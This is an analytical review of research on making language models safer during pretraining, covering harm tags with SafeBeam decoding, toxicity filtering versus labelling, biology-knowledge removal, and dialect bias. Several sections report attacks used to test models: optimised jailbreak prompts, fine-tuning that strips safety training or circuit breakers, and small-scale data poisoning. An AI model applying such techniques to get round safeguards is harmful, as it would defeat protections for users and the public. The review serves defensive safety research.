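Maini and colleagues tested the method by training models with 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the models that Korbak and colleagues used. The tag was one of several changes to the data. The researchers also used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages as text that explained the harm, which produced about 100 billion tokens. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and rewrote those dialogues as moral lessons in the style of educational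 websites.

They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. They tested each model after pretraining, after instruction and safety training, and after further training on school maths problems. The maths training simulates a customer adapting a finished model to a harmless task. Earlier research had found that even harmless training can undo safety training.

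| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction and safety training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further training on maths | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The researchers' main result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4% (8.3% elsewhere in the paper), comes from the last row. The conference version of Maini and colleagues' paper attributes this fall to filtering, rewriting, refusals with moral lessons, and harm tags together, so crediting any of it to the tags would require further evidence.

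The middle row shows that after safety training all three versions look nearly perfect, so a developer who stopped there would see little reason to change pretraining. But the maths problems undid most of the safety training in the standard model and much of it in the others. Maini and colleagues call the increase for their own models marginal, which understates it, since the rate without SafeBeam rose from 0.7% to 23.0%.

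### The tag's own share

The changes to the data were tested cumulatively, so the contribution of each can be roughly estimated. The table gives attack success rates after the maths training and the average score on nine tests of knowledge, common sense and maths.

| Training data | Attack success rate | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% | 42.7% |
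| Plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| Plus moral lessons | 23.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus harm tags and SafeBeam | 8.3% | – |

Harm tags and SafeBeam together account for 14.7 of the 30.5 points between the first and last rows. In relative terms, they cut the rate by 64%, compared with 41% for all the other changes combined. The paper in one place gives 20.0% instead of 23.0% for the model with moral lessons, and with that figure tags and SafeBeam would account for only 11.7 points. These shares also depend on the order in which the researchers added the changes. Tags in ordinary web text, without the refusals and rewritten pages, might have a larger or smaller effect.

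It is unclear how much of this reduction comes from the tag. The paper presents the 23.0% model both as the "safety pretraining" model and as the last step before tags, so it gives no separate figure for a tagged model that generates text without SafeBeam. Tagging may make a model safer under ordinary sampling, or it may have no effect unless a search uses the tags.

Beam search could also cause part of the drop. It favours the most probable text, which tends to be bland and repetitive, and a bland answer may fail to carry out a harmful request. Maini and colleagues report no result for plain beam search on the same model, which would have been an easy control because it only requires switching off the check. Having SafeBeam discard half of the beams at random would be another useful control.

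OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini both supplied the safety scores used to train the small classifier and judged whether the models' answers were harmful. This is a milder version of the circular evaluation that Hartmann and colleagues criticise, because judging a reply to a request is a different task from scoring a web page. But if GPT-4o-mini consistently overlooks some kind of harm, both the tags and the results will miss it.

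Maini and colleagues also tested tagging rates of 3%, 5% and 10%. They report that 5% gave the lowest attack success rate, but do not give the figures. A trade-off may explain this result. The first tag in a passage reveals that the passage is harmful, so the model can then predict further tags without using the surrounding words. At a rate of 10%, the first tag comes after about 10 words on average, so the model gets little training in recognising harm from the words alone. At 3%, it comes after about 33 words, but the model has fewer tags to learn from.

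### Tags in pretraining or only in fine-tuning

Several earlier studies had added similar tokens only during fine-tuning, which takes far less compute. Maini and colleagues also tested this by adding tags to some of the fine-tuning data of a model with standard pretraining. After the maths training, attacks on this model succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% for the model pretrained with tags. They conclude that tags added in fine-tuning are brittle, because the model has already learned unsafe behaviour and fine-tuning only hides it.

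The two models differed in their training data as well as in the timing of the tags. The model with the 8% rate had also trained on rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, whereas the model with the 30% rate had trained on ordinary web text. It is fairer to compare each model with its nearest equivalent without tags. Tags in fine-tuning lowered the rate by roughly a quarter, from 38.8% to about 30%. Pretraining with tags and using SafeBeam lowered it by almost two thirds, from 23.0% to 8.3%.

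If tags in fine-tuning had the same relative effect on a model with all the data changes, its rate would be about 18%. Adding the tags in pretraining instead of fine-tuning would then account for only about 10 of the 22 points between the two models. That is still a substantial advantage, and it agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding at 124 million parameters that early labels work better than late ones.

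It also has the same limitation, because the model with early tags was trained on far more tagged text. The researchers gave that model tagged examples again in fine-tuning to maintain the association, so tags in pretraining add to tags in fine-tuning and do not replace them.

### Starting the interventions later

Sam and colleagues studied when to introduce rewritten text, refusals and tags during pretraining. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced all three after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of training. Each model trained only on safe text until that point, so the 100% model amounts to one trained on filtered data.

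The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate in each test. "Optimised prompts" are harmful requests with added text that a computer search has chosen to make that particular model comply.

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction and safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on maths | 0% or 20% | 0% |
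| Optimised prompts | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam worked best in three of the four tests when training included tags from the start. This is probably because SafeBeam depends on how well the model predicts the tag, and that model had the most training at this. Under ordinary sampling, starting training with a period of safe text usually helped.

The last row doesn't fit this pattern, because SafeBeam resisted optimised prompts much better when the tags had started late. Sam and colleagues call this surprising and offer no explanation. Chance may have played a part. Each training run occupied 32 high-end graphics processors for six to seven days, which makes repeat runs expensive. The error bars for ordinary sampling come from repeated sampling of answers, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

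The amount of synthetic data (rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons) also differed between runs. This data and the tags were part of the training mixture for 600 billion tokens in the first run, 480 billion in the second, 240 billion in the third and none in the fourth, so an earlier start also meant more synthetic text and more tags. That difference could fully explain why SafeBeam did best with the earliest start. It can't easily explain the results for ordinary sampling, where the run with the most synthetic data was often not the safest, unless too much of that data does harm. A cleaner test would give every run the same number of synthetic and tagged tokens, packed more densely in the runs that started later.

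These results suggest that a developer can hold back harmful text for the first fifth of training, and perhaps longer, without making the final model less safe under ordinary sampling. They do not settle Korbak and colleagues' Fresh Start Hypothesis, that models learn good behaviour more easily than they forget bad behaviour, because these models trained on safe text first and had no bad behaviour to forget.

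### The model that saw only safe text

Training on safe text alone produced the least safe base model in Sam and colleagues' study. In Maini and colleagues' earlier tests, it also did worse after the maths training than training on ordinary web text (43.8% against 38.8%). They argue that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them.

A five-point difference between two training runs is modest, and it appeared only after a round of maths training that could affect two models differently by chance. The comparison within the timing study is less direct, because the other models had refusals and rewritten text as well as tagged harmful text. The results therefore don't show that a model needs to read raw abuse. Adding the rewritten pages, which discuss harmful subjects without containing the original text, lowered the attack success rate from 43.8% to 33.6%.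 The safe-only model may have been vulnerable because it lacked any explanation of harm, which a developer can supply without putting the harmful text back.

### Capability and harmless requests

The choice of starting point made little difference to ordinary abilities. Sam and colleagues' models averaged between 35.6% and 37.2% on tests of science, common sense, trivia and maths, with no sign that tags or synthetic data had seriously damaged any of them. Maini and colleagues also found almost no change in their averages as they added the other interventions, but they give no average for the model with tags, so their claim of no loss in performance does not cover that model.

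Small models also have little ability to lose on some of these tests. Maini and colleagues' models scored between 27.1% and 28.8% on MMLU, where guessing among the four possible answers would score about 25%. On the maths problems, accuracy fell from 7.0% with ordinary web text to 4.7% with all the data changes except tags. The drop is a third of the original score, though a small number of problems could account for it.

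A model can also become less useful by refusing harmless requests. Maini and colleagues tested for this with 300 requests that sound harmful but are not. The safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the standard one, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from unnecessary refusals.

Sam and colleagues tested the models on everyday requests, using both ordinary sampling and SafeBeam. Models with earlier interventions complied slightly more often under ordinary sampling. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but their answers were more helpful when they did comply. The researchers counted answers containing the tag separately. They suggest that a company could replace such answers with a stock refusal in a real product. This would also close the gap in the published algorithm, but any tag that appeared by mistake would turn a useful answer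 into a refusal.

SafeBeam increased refusals only slightly, which is encouraging because it discards half of its beams even when the request is harmless. But the judge only sorted answers into categories such as "compliant and helpful", so it did not measure whether SafeBeam made the writing duller or more repetitive. A search that favours probable text is more likely to cause those problems than extra refusals.

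### What the tags change inside the model

Sam and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal activity differed between safe and harmful text. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activity that 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts produced in each model's final layer. They measured the probe's performance with AUC, on which random guessing scores 50%.

The probe's AUC was highest on models trained with tags from the start, and without tags an earlier start helped only slightly. Sam and colleagues interpret the higher AUC as a much cleaner separation of harmful and safe content. However, all the final-layer scores were roughly between 78% and 83%, so the best model was only a few points ahead. The probe also did fairly well on the model trained only on safe text, which suggests that a model learns most of the distinction from ordinary language.

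The training method would produce a small gain almost by definition, because the final layer supplies the information for predicting the next token, and a model can't predict harm tags unless that layer contains some information about harm. Probes on the first and middle layers showed a similar trend but separated the texts less well, with scores of about 60% to 71%. The probe results confirm that the models learned the tag's meaning, but they don't show that a model trained with the tag is less inclined to write harmful text when no search uses the tag.

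Other researchers could answer that question by sampling from a tagged model with SafeBeam switched off, but locuslab's published model, *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, may not have been trained with the tag. Its file name lists rewriting, refusals and moral education but not the tag. If that list is complete, anyone checking the tag's effect would have to pretrain a model, which takes about 5,000 hours of processor time at this size.

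## Whether a model should see toxic text at all, 2023 to 2026

Harm tags, like the "good" and "bad" tokens before them, keep harmful text in the training data. Deleting that text is simpler, and in the ideal case it would work as well as a "good" label with the same threshold. Labelling is therefore worthwhile only if a model learns something useful from toxic text. Such text might add to the model's general knowledge, help it recognise abuse, or make its behaviour easier to correct later.

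The experiments with labels gave this premise little support, because models trained on filtered text did about as well as models trained on labelled text on GLUE and at recognising offensive text. Other researchers have tested the premise more directly by changing how much unlabelled toxic text a model is trained on.

### Toxicity filters at five thresholds

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to measure how the age, sources and filtering of training data affect a model. For each of five toxicity thresholds, they removed the documents that Perspective scored above it and trained a new model on the rest. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

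The table shows their results for C4. The toxic output columns cover RealToxicityPrompts and seem to give the probability of toxicity. Detection combines four tests of how well the model recognises hateful or offensive text. The last two columns show the change from the unfiltered model.

| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Detection | Question answering |
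|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, below 0.06 removed | 92% | 87.8% | 49.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 removed | 98% | 84.3% | 41.9% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 removed | 95% | 81.1% | 40.3% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 removed | 86% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 removed | 76% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 removed | 61% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

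Stricter filters steadily reduced toxic output, but the models also got worse at detecting toxicity and answering questions. The thresholds are hard to compare with those in other studies. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the data here, but only 0.6% of the documents in Welbl and colleagues' version of C4 scored that high. Much of the difference probably comes from pages containing words on a list of swear words, which made up 21% of the data here and were missing from their version.

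The loss in detection is the more direct evidence for keeping toxic text. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of each task before testing it, and the filtered models still did worse. But on C4 the loss was small until the strictest filtering threshold. Most of the drop at that threshold came from two sets of adversarial hate speech, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. On the Pile, the same threshold removed about as much data but reduced detection by only 2.7%. Each figure comes from a single pretraining run, so the sharp drop on C4 may be partly due to chance.

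The loss in question answering is harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues say it may come from having less data, but that is probably not the whole explanation. In their own results, a filter for writing quality removed 54% of C4 and still improved question answering by 0.7%, so it evidently also matters which documents a filter removes.

Longpre and colleagues found that the documents in C4 that Perspective scored as toxic were on average 2.5 times as long as others and scored higher for quality. In the Pile, books had both the most profanity and some of the best writing. A filter that deletes a novel because its characters swear also deletes hundreds of pages of good prose. The drop in question answering may therefore come mostly from losing that prose, rather than from losing the insults. Removing only the abusive sentences might avoid most of the damage, but Longpre and colleagues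 filtered whole documents.

The inverse filter's results are similarly ambiguous. Removing the least toxic 8% of the data improved both toxicity detection and question answering, perhaps because much of that text was boilerplate. A very low toxicity score doesn't show that writing is useful, so a "good" label as strict as Korbak and colleagues' token could favor poor text. Their own "good" text may have been better, because they used a different classifier and scored sentences.

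Longpre and colleagues concluded that during pretraining, developers should prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxicity, since later methods can reduce toxic output. Their study did not test whether those methods work better on a model that has seen more abusive text.

### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus a varying amount of text from 4chan. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

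Adding 4chan posts had little effect on general ability. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, MMLU accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan, 32.8% at a 20% share and 31.4% at 25%. The average on eight other tests stayed at 51% or 52%. The MMLU scores are close to chance, so they could hide a loss that would appear in larger models. The models recognized toxic text better as the 4chan share rose, in line with Longpre and colleagues' results.

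To test whether the models had also formed a clearer internal concept of toxicity, Li and colleagues trained probes on each attention head, one of the many small units that pass information between positions in a text. The probes classified sentences from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about 13 demographic groups, as toxic or harmless. Their average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none. The model with 4chan text also had more heads that separated toxic from harmless sentences especially well, which matters more for later correction.

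They then steered the models away from toxicity with inference-time intervention. This method finds the direction in each attention head's activity that correlates with toxicity and pushes the activity the other way while the model writes. They steered 30 heads at three strengths. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model, which gave the best results. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and the loss is measured on ordinary web text.

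| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
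| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic at every steering strength. When 4chan data made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model.

Comparing the models at the same steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering damaged it more. Its perplexity rose by 84%, against 32% for the clean model. At similar levels of loss, the advantage on ToxiGen remains large, but on RealToxicityPrompts it nearly disappears. The 4chan model scored 14.3 there at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model scored 13.3 at 2.88. The ToxiGen result may also be inflated, because Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen and may have taken the steering directions from those probes.

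Their results with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, are more convincing. After DPO, the clean model scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and the 10% model scored 13.0, with almost identical losses (2.71 and 2.73). Even a 5% share, closer to what ordinary web text contains, lowered the score to 19.9. The benefit was small after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where the clean model scored 28.0 and the 10% model scored 25.8.

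The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. Li and colleagues used a computer search to look for prompts that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, but with 200 requests, chance could easily produce a gap of that size between the two models.

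### Why a clearer concept might be easier to correct

Li and colleagues explain their results by how a network stores features, meaning properties of a text such as its topic or tone. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Let $h$ be the model's internal activity, $v$ the direction for toxicity and $u$ the direction for some other feature, both of length 1. Steering away from toxicity with strength $\alpha$ changes $h$ to $h - \alpha v$, and the reading for the other feature becomes

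$$u \cdot (h - \alpha v) = u \cdot h - \alpha\,(u \cdot v)$$

If the two directions are at right angles, $u \cdot v$ is zero and the other feature doesn't change. If $u \cdot v$ is 0.8, a push of 10 units against toxicity also moves the other feature by 8. Steering would then disturb, for example, the model's knowledge of medical vocabulary almost as much as its tendency to insult people. Li and colleagues define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature, ignoring the sign.

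They tested how entanglement depends on the training data, using a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. Even the best arrangement under that constraint has an average entanglement of at least 0.43. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high. Adding examples of that group reduced its entanglement sharply, towards the average for the other features. A rare concept seems to share its direction with common ones, and its direction becomes more distinct as it appears more often in the data.

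By analogy, a model trained on heavily cleaned text would have a blurred concept of toxicity, and correcting it would do more damage elsewhere. But Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in the Olmo models, and the steering results fit this account poorly. If the 4chan model's concept of toxicity overlapped less with others, steering at the same strength should have harmed the model less. At medium and strong settings, steering harmed it about twice as much. The same nominal strength may have changed the 4chan model's activity more, which would make the comparison unfair, but Li and colleagues did not report whether it did.

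A clearer concept could also help because its direction is easier to find. If a probe's estimate is 60 degrees off the true direction, only half of the push acts against toxicity and the rest affects something else. This would explain why weak steering worked so much better on the 4chan model for the same small rise in loss. It also fits the higher probe accuracy, although an average gain of one point is modest evidence for this explanation of such a large effect.

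### What the experiment leaves open about labels

Li and colleagues showed that toxic text can make later correction easier, which supports the premise behind labelling. They left the 4chan text unlabelled, however, so they did not show that labels add anything. They compared their approach with two rival methods, MEDA and INST, which scored 28.3 and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, hardly better than the clean model's 31.2. Steering on the 4chan model did far better.

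This was a hard test for the labels. They describe MEDA as putting the exact toxicity score in each label and "toxicity: 0" in the prompt, although Prabhumoye and colleagues had found that exact scores barely worked. If the labelled models were also trained only on C4, as the layout of the results suggests, their training data contained very little toxic text to contrast with the clean label. A more useful experiment would add the same 4chan posts with a toxic label. That model might keep the clear concept of toxicity without becoming more toxic when it isn't steered.

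Such a model would also be safer to publish, because anyone who downloads an open model can switch off steering. Without steering, the 10% model was about 50% more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts than the clean one.

### Dangerous knowledge

The strongest results in favour of removing text concern biological weapons rather than toxicity. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents that could help someone build such a weapon, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge through further training.

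Their filter worked in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list drawn from 24,453 relevant papers. It passed documents with at least two of these terms to a classifier, which kept harmless biology and rejected the rest. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so the whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version deleted every document flagged in the first stage, about 8% of the pretraining data.

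On multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, accuracy fell from 43.6% without filtering to 33.9% with a version that used the classifier in the last part of training, compared with 25% for guessing. General ability barely changed. MMLU accuracy fell from 45.7% to 44.7%, and LAMBADA accuracy rose from 51.9% to 54.1%.

The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, and they still showed less knowledge of it than the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. It failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles.

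When the prompt contained a passage with the dangerous information needed to answer a question, filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage.

### Why both results can hold

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge but fails for propensities, which are tendencies such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. A laboratory method, for example, consists of precise facts that appear in few documents. A model that has never read them can't work them out from ordinary text, and an attacker who wants to teach them has to find good material. The researchers who built the biology test and its training papers reported spending over $200,000 on them and related datasets.

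A model needs almost no special knowledge to write an insult. Even if it is trained only on polite text, it learns the words "stupid" and "worthless" and how to address a person as "you". A few hostile lines in a prompt are enough to show it how to combine them. Filtering toxic text out of the training data makes insults rare in the model's ordinary output, as Longpre and colleagues found, but leaves the model able to write them. It may also remove the examples from which a model learns to recognise and avoid abuse.

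To test the idea, O'Brien and colleagues took two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter chat models, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They attacked both by fine-tuning them on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant. It was also much more likely to comply when the prompt contained examples of compliance. In Maini and colleagues' own work, a model trained only on safe data had also been less safe than one trained on ordinary data after further training on maths.

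The results of the two experiments contrast sharply, but the experiments differ in more than the kind of harm. The biology models were four times as large as the chat models, had no chat training and answered multiple-choice questions. The chat models had to refuse requests, and answering many of those requests would have required knowledge as well as willingness. Neither experiment measured how quickly a model trained on data filtered for toxicity learns to write insults. A fairer test would filter both dangerous biology and abuse from one model's training data, then count the examples needed to restore each.

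Some toxicity also depends on knowledge. A model can't guess coded slurs or the in-jokes of hate groups from polite text, so filtering them out of the training data might keep it from using them. But a model that moderates comments needs to know these terms, and labeling the toxic text would let it learn them while marking them as language to avoid.

Developers can reasonably use this distinction to choose between removing text and labelling it. Removal suits a weapons manual, because a model trained on a labelled copy would still learn the contents, and anyone with its weights could try to extract them. Labelled exposure is more useful and less risky for abusive language, which a model can produce anyway.

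### What developers do now

Some developers have filtered toxic text for years. Of 17 well-known models that Longpre and colleagues listed in 2023, four had a toxicity filter. The filters ranged from a list of banned words to a classifier. By 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had publicly mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues complained that none of the developers they cited had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

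Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open model that has 501 billion parameters, uses 23 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. According to the report's introduction, the company filtered harmful content and personal information from the pretraining data. Later training taught the model to refuse harmful requests. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These results reflect both the filtering and the later training, so they don't show how much filtering contributed.

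Reflection AI gives much more detail about filtering for quality. After deduplication, its quality filters cut English web text from 47.0 to 6.7 trillion tokens, a reduction of 86%. In Longpre and colleagues' tests, removing low-quality text raised toxic output by 7% to 11%, possibly because the classifier favoured text that resembled books. Beam may behave differently, because Reflection AI trained its own quality classifier and tested it partly on well-written documents about taboo subjects. A developer who filters for quality should measure toxicity again afterwards.

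Developers of large models mention labels much less often than filters. PaLM 2 (2023) remains the clearest example of a large model trained with toxicity tokens. Step 3.5 Flash shows that labelling every training example is practical at the scale of training in 2026, but the labels its developers describe do not cover toxicity.

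## Whether labels protect minority dialects better than removal

Labeling toxic text instead of removing it also keeps the harmless dialect text that a biased classifier mistakes for abuse. Prabhumoye and colleagues give this as a reason not to filter, because filtering with Perspective could remove text by African American authors, whereas their method removes nothing. Korbak and colleagues similarly warn that less varied training data can amplify social biases. The argument is that if dialect text stays in the training data, the model learns the dialect and therefore serves people who write in it.

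Nobody seems to have published a dialect test of a model trained with toxicity labels. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's bias against marginalised communities could affect their method, but did not measure the effect. The evidence for each step is therefore indirect.

### How much dialect text is left to label

Labels can preserve only the text that earlier filters have let through. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model to look for African American English (AAE) in 12 large collections of training text. In most of them, AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. In FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, it made up 0.0009%, or 15,907 documents out of 1.8 billion. Maini and colleagues trained their models with harm tags partly on FineWeb-Edu. Tagging such a collection instead of filtering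 it can preserve very little AAE, because hardly any is left.

A crude filter such as a list of banned words can do much of this damage by itself. Deas and colleagues' counts imply that C4's list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those in AAE. A developer who labels toxic text instead of filtering it out with a classifier, but keeps the word list, will still lose those documents.

Filters for language and writing quality have a similar bias. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters, including toxicity filters, on equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove the AAE pages. Toxicity labels would replace only some of these filters.

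Much of the text that survives filtering is also a poor guide to how people speak. Three native speakers of African American English (AAE) with linguistics training judged 1,054 texts from C4. Even among texts that the dialect model rated at least 90% likely to be AAE, only 23% had recognisable AAE features. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. In the filtered version of C4, the annotators thought that 51% of the texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

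The annotators also judged 28.9% of the AAE texts in filtered C4 inappropriate for a language model to generate, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Both shares were higher before filtering, so the word list did remove some text that speakers object to. Labelling would keep that text along with the genuine AAE, and a toxicity label does not distinguish the two.

### An illustrative calculation

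Suppose a collection has 10,000 sentences, 200 (2%) of them in African American English (AAE). Insults are equally common in both groups, but a toxicity classifier flags 20% of the AAE sentences and 5% of the others. These invented rates are close to the error rates of one classifier that Sap and colleagues tested in 2019.

The classifier labels 160 African American English (AAE) sentences and 9,310 others "good", so AAE makes up 1.7% of the good text. It labels 40 AAE sentences and 490 others "bad", so AAE makes up 7.5% of the bad text. Filtering would train the model only on the good text, while labelling trains it on both. But when prompted with the "good" label, a model that has learned the labels perfectly writes AAE 1.7% of the time, the same rate as the filtered model.

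A stricter threshold widens the gap. The table is based on the assumption that, on a suitable scale, both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the AAE curve shifted towards higher toxicity. The rates of 20% and 5% then imply a shift of 0.8 standard deviations, which gives the other two rows.

| Threshold | AAE flagged | Other text flagged | AAE sentences labelled good | AAE share of good text | AAE share of bad text |
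|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20% | 5% | 160 of 200 | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| Medium | 79% | 50% | 42 of 200 | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Strict | 99.3% | 95% | 1 or 2 of 200 | 0.3% | 2.1% |

The strict row resembles the setting of Korbak and colleagues, who labelled about 5% of sentences "good". Under these assumptions, a model would write AAE about a seventh as often after "good" as in ordinary text. Nobody has measured the actual figure for their data, and it could be higher or lower.

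The amount of AAE that labels preserve also depends on the threshold. At the loose threshold, labelling gives the model 40 more AAE sentences than filtering does, an increase of a quarter. At the strict threshold, it gives the model almost all of the 200 sentences instead of one or two. Labels therefore improve coverage most at strict thresholds, where the "good" label also suppresses the dialect most in the model's own writing.

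In practice, developers may apply a strict label to the kind of text that they would otherwise have filtered loosely, as Prabhumoye and colleagues did. In the table, the model with the loose filter writes AAE 1.7% of the time and the model with the strict label 0.3%, so in this case removal would leave more AAE in the model's writing than labels would.

### Understanding AAE and writing it

A model can understand a dialect it rarely writes, and many speakers of that dialect may prefer this. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Finch and others in which speakers of African American English (AAE) rated a chatbot that wrote AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that wrote standard English. It also cites interviews in which AAE speakers described their frustration at having to switch to standard English to get good results. For an everyday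 assistant, understanding a dialect seems to matter more than writing it. Writing it becomes more important for fiction, dialogue and song lyrics, or when a user asks for a reply in AAE.

The case for labels is strongest when the goal is for a model to understand a dialect. Korbak and colleagues' model must have learned most of its English from text labelled "bad", yet its LAMBADA score did not drop. The label evidently doesn't stop a model from learning the language of the text it marks. A model could presumably learn AAE grammar in the same way, if the data contained enough of it.

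But the model also learns the classifier's bias against AAE. In the loose row of the table, an AAE sentence is four times as likely as any other to carry the "bad" label. The model could therefore flag AAE too often if a company used it to moderate comments. One of the main arguments for keeping toxic text is that it helps models recognise abuse, so this bias would do harm in a task that labels are meant to improve.

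Keeping toxic text may also affect speakers of African American English (AAE) more than others. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, found that a small amount of poisoned training data made LLaMA models clearly more toxic in response to AAE inputs but had comparatively little effect on their responses to standard English. They did not test labelled pretraining, which might prevent the effect.

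### An AAE prompt after a "good" label

What a "good" token does to an AAE prompt that follows it is a matter of inference. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, a model that had learned its labels perfectly would follow

$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) \propto p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$$

The first factor favours replies that fit the prompt, and the second favours replies the classifier is more likely to label "good". Suppose the model would answer an AAE prompt in AAE 90% of the time without a label, and the classifier scores only the reply. With the rates in the table, the "good" label reduces that share to 88% at the loose threshold, 79% at the medium one and 56% at the strict one. The prompt still has a strong influence, but at the strict threshold the label would shift about a third of all replies from AAE to standard English.

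That shift alone might not bother users who prefer replies in standard English. A greater risk is that the replies get worse, because the training data contains so few examples of AAE labelled "good". Deas and colleagues found AAE in 0.08% of the documents they could examine in the Pile. At that rate, Korbak and colleagues' sample of 1.95 million documents would contain about 1,500 AAE documents. If only 0.7% of the sentences in those documents were labelled "good", as in the strict row, the training data would include about 11 documents' worth of AAE with that label. Xu and colleagues found that detoxified models gave worse replies to AAE prompts. A labelled model could fail in the same way, even though its training data includes the AAE that a filter would remove.

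A test would also have to account for bias unrelated to toxicity labels. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six instruction-tuned open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and found that they preferred standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in AAE. Grammar triggered this preference most strongly, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". A fair test would compare two models trained on the same text, one with labels and one without, and give each the same AAE prompts and their standard English translations. Groenwold and colleagues' pairs of tweets would be a good starting point. Running the labelled model with and without the "good" token would separate what it has learned about AAE from what the token suppresses.

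### Harm tags and dialect

A harm tag avoids putting a label in front of the prompt, but SafeBeam could still discard harmless text in African American English (AAE). That risk is also an inference, since Maini and colleagues do not appear to have tested their models on dialects.

The risk starts with the two classifiers that decide which text gets tags. Maini and colleagues trained the smaller one on 30,000 random documents from FineWeb, which were mostly safe, and 9,000 toxic examples from 4chan, ToxiGen and Jigsaw's comments. Deas and colleagues estimate that 0.03% of FineWeb is in AAE, so those 30,000 documents would have included only about nine in the dialect, too few for a classifier to learn that AAE is usually harmless. The larger classifier may have learned more about the dialect.

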